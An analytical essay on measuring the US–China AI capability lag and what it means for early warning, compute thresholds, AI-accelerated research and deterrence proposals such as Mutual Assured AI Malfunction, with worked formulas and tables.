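Benchmark tuning distorts measured lags as well as estimates of g. Open models look almost twice as close on public benchmarks as on private ones, and *How far behind are open models* names benchmark tuning and leaked test questions as the likely reasons. The paper suggests that the lag on real work is longer still, because large closed labs have more business customers and more varied data. If the compute ratio is tenfold and compute grows fivefold a year, a five-month lag implies a g of 50 and a nine-month lag implies a g of about 4, so this bias alone could explain much of the disagreement about g.

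Some errors make the lag look too long. To keep their questions private, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath material, which may have raised closed models' scores on that benchmark. Small choices in the test can also matter. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

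Release dates are a poor guide to when a lab first had a capability. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Qwen3-235B, which scored slightly below o3, came out on 25 July 2025, seven months after the announcement and a little over three months after the release. Both Chinese and American labs have internal versions before they announce or release a model, so the measured lag matches the real one only if both sides hold their models back for equally long. If the leader waits four months before a release and the rival waits one, a measured lag of seven months is really ten.

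An observer who sees only public models will underestimate how far the frontier has moved, and so how long China will need to match it. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release publicly, is one model such an observer would miss. It does not change the eight-month lag between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because that lag compares when the two countries reached the same level. If Chinese labs also keep their best models private, the true lag is shorter than the measured one. Comparisons limited to open-weight models already leave out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max. Heim told Ostrovsky that the best metrics are not available.

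Rankings also change with every release. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after American labs released newer models. A comparison made in July would have suggested that China had nearly caught up.

A lag can be measured only after the rival has closed it. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. CAISI gives it 32%, well above GLM-5.2, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Until a Chinese model scores 76%, the time needed to close that gap can only be forecast. AISI likewise says its own figure of four to seven months does not predict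 whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

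## How much warning time an outside observer can count on

A government that wants to act before a rival reaches a capability has less time than the lag. Its information about the rival is months old when it arrives, and checking and acting on it takes more months. These delays use up a small part of the lag if methods improve slowly, but they can use up all of it if methods improve quickly.

### From the lag to a warning window

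The warning window, W, is the time between an observer's learning how far a rival is from a capability and the rival's reaching it. If the observer's data have an age of a, the window is the lag minus that age:

W = T − a

The observer also needs some time, c, to confirm the data and respond. The time to spare is therefore T − a − c.

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the compute that a capability currently requires, and its compute does not grow. The observer's data are six months old, and a response takes three months.

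| Rate g | Lag, from the date of the data | Warning window | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| 3 | 25 | 19 | 16 |
| 10 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 50 | 7 | 1 | none (2 months late) |

At g = 2, the observer has about two and a half years to respond. At g = 50, the rival is only a month away when the observer reads the data, so it is already too late for any response that takes three months.

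Growth in the rival's compute reduces the time to spare. If its compute grows fivefold a year, the time to spare is three months at g = 2 and one month at g = 3, and the response comes two months late at g = 10.

Anson Ho's interval for Epoch AI puts g between 2 and 50. If the logarithm of g follows a bell curve with that interval, the chance that the observer is already too late is roughly 27% when the rival's compute is fixed and roughly 75% when it grows fivefold a year.

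Cutting the age of the data from six months to one adds five months to the window at any rate of progress g. To gain the same five months from a wider compute gap, the leader would have to make the gap 1.3 times as large at g = 2 and 5 times as large at g = 50.

Outside observers have to get some of their information from the leader, which will probably encounter a dangerous capability first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments set up ways for the largest investors in compute to share what they find. If a company releases a model before recognising that it has a dangerous capability, governments also lose the time until the company recognises it.

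The time needed to respond also depends on the kind of danger. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design.

### What old data hide

If a rival's methods improve by a factor of g per year, they will have improved by a factor of g^a by the time an observer's data are a years old. Six months of unobserved improvement has the same effect as multiplying the rival's compute by 1.4 at g = 2, 1.7 at g = 3, 3.2 at g = 10 and 7 at g = 50. A rival that appears from the data to have a tenth of the compute it needs may be short by a factor of 7 at g = 2, or only 1.4 at g = 50.

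As long as methods are improving, old data about them always make the rival look further away than it is, while a mistake in a chip count can make it look either stronger or weaker.

An observer can keep the hardware figures fairly current with satellite images, but evidence about methods comes mostly from released models, which are already dated when they come out. If a developer trains a model for three months and then holds it back for four, its methods are at least seven months old at release. At g = 10, seven months correspond to a factor of 3.8.

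AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching chips, compute and data centres can miss progress in algorithms, architectures and learning from data. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, whose release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. But Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, to be roughly on trend. If he was right, officials who had allowed for a year of ordinary progress would have been less surprised.

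A rival can also make the information worse on purpose. AI Frontiers suggests that, to avoid provoking sabotage, China might spread false reports that understate its progress. Outsiders currently learn a lot about Chinese methods from openly released Chinese models, and they would learn less if Chinese labs kept their best models closed.

### How quickly a compute threshold loses force

Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Such a threshold becomes less effective at the rate g. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because training a model with a dangerous capability currently takes that much compute, which a developer could supply with 100,000 chips over a few months. Eighteen months later, training a model with the same capability takes far less.

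| Rate g | Fall in 18 months | Compute now needed | Chips now needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 19,000 |
| 10 | 32-fold | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3,200 |
| 50 | 350-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 280 |

The same decay affects an intelligence agency that waits for a rival to build a 100,000-chip cluster before raising the alarm. At g = 10, a cluster of 3,200 chips would be enough after 18 months, and it would be much harder for outsiders to find.

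The threshold still covers leaders' newest models because leaders train with more compute each year. Pilz and colleagues therefore think that oversight of large compute investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". But the threshold misses followers, who reach the same capability later with less compute.

To lower the threshold on a schedule, the regulator has to guess g. If the regulator assumes g = 3 and the true rate is 10, then after 18 months a developer can reach the capability with a sixth of the revised threshold. If the regulator assumes 50 and the true rate is 3, the revised threshold is 68 times too low after the same period, and the rules cover many models that lack the capability.

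Eth and Davidson (2025) warn in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that very fast software progress would soon make compute-based measures outdated for leading developers. They recommend monitoring companies' research progress and testing the most powerful systems that companies use internally.

### When the rate itself rises

So far g has been constant. If it changes, the lag ends when the gains accumulated along the way add up to the logarithm of the compute ratio:

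∫ ln g(t) dt = ln R, with t running from 0 to T

With a constant g, the left side is T × ln g, which gives back the usual formula. Now let ln g double every year from a starting rate g₀. The integral becomes ln g₀ × (2^T − 1) / ln 2, and solving for T gives

T = log₂(1 + ln R × ln 2 / ln g₀)

For a tenfold gap and a starting rate of 3, the term in brackets is 2.45 and T is 1.29 years, or about 15.5 months instead of 25. The rate rises from 3 to 9 after a year and to about 15 by the time the rival catches up.

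The next table applies this to the earlier case, in which the age of the data and the time needed to respond add up to nine months. All lags are in months.

| Starting rate | Lag if the rate is constant | Lag if ln g doubles yearly | Time to spare if ln g doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 21 | 12 |
| 3 | 25 | 15.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 9 | almost none |
| 50 | 7 | 6 | none (3 months late) |

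Accelerating growth shortens the lag most when growth starts out slow, because a longer lag leaves more time for the growth rate, g, to rise. An observer who hopes that g is near 2 therefore also needs it to stay there.

Acceleration also makes estimates of g go out of date, because analysts measure g from models that developers have already released. If an analyst correctly measured g = 3 a year ago and ln g has been doubling yearly since, she would expect a tenfold gap to last 25 months, but it would last about nine and a half months.

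### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The main reason to expect a rising rate is that AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how quickly their ability to help has grown. Success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic cautions that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI systems speed up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

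Anthropic's own evidence is mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that the parts of a job that stay slow limit how much the whole job can speed up. If writing code took 40% of a project and became instant, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast.

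In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If that 26% of the work had previously taken 26% of the time and Claude now did it instantly, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to eliminate half the time the research takes.

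If ln g rises in proportion to the speed of research, a 1.35-fold speed-up would raise g from 3 to 4.4 and cut the lag for a tenfold gap from 25 months to 19. A twofold speed-up would raise g to 9 and cut the lag to 12.6 months. Both of these higher values of g are probably overestimates, since research also needs compute for experiments.

However, METR's public records of discoveries show no clear change in pace, though they would miss improvements that companies keep secret. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it unlikely that the trend will stall, because no curve is flattening yet. The company sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising while humans still decide the direction of research, and it treats full self-improvement as a separate scenario.

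The evidence so far supports some acceleration inside the leading companies, though its size is unknown. Whether it shortens the lag depends on who benefits, and the first to benefit is the developer with the best models and enough chips to run them. If that developer keeps the resulting methods secret, its lead grows while the rival's time to match today's best model hardly changes. But the acceleration is a direct concern for a Chinese observer watching an American lab.

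### The software-only feedback loop

Eth and Davidson examine what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The compute needed to train a frontier model is enough to run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and will soon be enough to run millions. Eth and Davidson guess that this extra labour could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. A tenfold gap would then close in three to seven months, even without further acceleration.

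Further acceleration depends on the returns to software research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency gives the developer twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement is harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

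In the example with r = 0.7, the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days, so efficiency grows tenfold in about five months. If each doubling instead takes 63% as long as the last (r = 3), tenfold growth takes about two months. An observer with six-month-old data would be too late in both cases, so the initial jump in research labour matters more for warning time than whether the loop later speeds up or slows down.

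Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1. They cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of these estimates concern the efficiency of training or of older algorithms, so they transfer imperfectly to language models.

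Ho sees errors in both directions in estimates of r for language models. The estimates assumed that software improves threefold a year, and using his best guess of tenfold would raise them several-fold. But they also included gains that were attributed to researchers and actually came from scaling up training compute. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could not get those gains, so excluding them would lower r.

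He concludes that a software-only explosion is less likely than he had thought, though still possible. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%. At that rate, a tenfold gap would last 2.4 months.

Two physical limits would still slow the loop. A fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute, so developers could shorten both. Developers would have to use less compute per model to do so, and nobody has tested how far that can go.

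### Choosing between false alarms and missed warnings

An observer who needs nine months in total must act before the rival is within nine months of the capability. With fixed compute, the rival reaches that point when the latest data show a shortfall of g^0.75.

| Rate g | Shortfall in the data at which the observer must act | The same, if the rival's compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
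| 2 | 1.7-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 3 | 2.3-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 10 | 5.6-fold | 19-fold |
| 50 | 19-fold | 63-fold |

An observer who plans for g = 50 acts as soon as the data show a 19-fold shortfall, which is about three and a half years early if the true rate is 2 and the rival's compute is fixed. An observer who plans for g = 2 waits until the data show a 1.7-fold shortfall. If the true rate is 50, the rival has had the capability for more than four months by the time those data arrive, and the observer responds more than seven months late.

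Which error to risk depends on the cost of each. Let p be the probability that waiting any longer would be too late, M the cost of a missed jump and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting now is better if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a jump is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the observer should act once p exceeds 10%. Ho's interval gives a 10% chance that g is above 50, so the observer should act at a 19-fold shortfall. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is a 5.6-fold shortfall.

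The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the response. Gathering more information, testing defences or patching software does little harm, so an observer can start early, assuming that g is high. Sabotage can start a war. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to a breakthrough, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Attacking on that basis could bring retaliation. In the opposite error, American spy agencies miss a powerful new architecture and China reaches the breakthrough first.

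Uncertainty can also make both sides act earlier than either wants. If each side expects to be attacked once it looks close to a breakthrough, each has a reason to strike first. AI Frontiers calls this a preemptive spiral.

### What deterrence proposals assume about noticing in time

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that depends on early warning. A state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, starting with covert or cyber attacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to discourage such bids. The three are mainly concerned about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

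In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement, as their example of a red line. They say most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They also point out that frontier data centres are open to attack, because they are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that security at most labs is lax.

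An observer's warning time depends on where in the estimated range of months to years a recursion falls. If a recursion takes six months and a response takes three, the observer has to learn of it within three months of its start. If it takes two years, even the six-month-old data of the earlier example leave 15 months to spare. Hendrycks and Khoja mention a critic, David Abecassis, who thinks a recursion could take only days to weeks, in which case a three-month response would be too slow.

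MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that a recursion is the latest possible point to react and leaves little margin for error. A developer can also approach it gradually, giving AI systems slightly more of the research each month, so that no single step clearly crosses the line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

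That reply deals with how clear the threat is, but the observer still has to notice the project. Hendrycks and Khoja propose data-centre inspections and technology to verify where chips are, which would provide fresher data and faster confirmation. MIRI considers this circular, because states would have to threaten an attack over a line they cannot yet monitor to get the access they need to monitor it.

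MIRI would instead draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Observers can monitor these far more easily, and they would be acting at a larger shortfall in the trigger table. But a fixed limit on compute would become less effective as methods improved, and MIRI acknowledges that the earlier line would delay some benefits of advanced AI. It would also cause more false alarms if states attacked over clusters that served ordinary customers.

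Fast progress weakens sabotage as well as detection. If an attack destroyed half of a rival's chips and the rival never replaced them, the attack would delay the rival by one halving time, which is 12 months at g = 2, 3.6 months at g = 10 and 2 months at g = 50. MIRI doubts that many attacks would do even that much damage. Developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage, partly because they think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

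Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the debate from the position of China watching the United States. Delaney thinks progress would probably be slow enough for China to notice. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China off guard, but he would find this surprising, given how steady progress has been. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then respond with threats or attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that China's response slows AI development by at least six months.

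Other analysts worry about the effects of the threats themselves. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game between the United States and China. In this game, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but each side's incentives lead to mutual sabotage, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but argue that this risk comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

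Some proposals rely less on early warning. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient so that a rival has less to gain from attacking it. Resilience helps even if warning comes too late, but it takes time to build and cannot stop the rival from reaching the capability.

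CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that the arrival of human-level AI may not be a distinct event or visible to outsiders. It urges the US government to track the inputs to AI development and the performance of the leading systems. It also recommends that officials rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese project, including when and how they would act.
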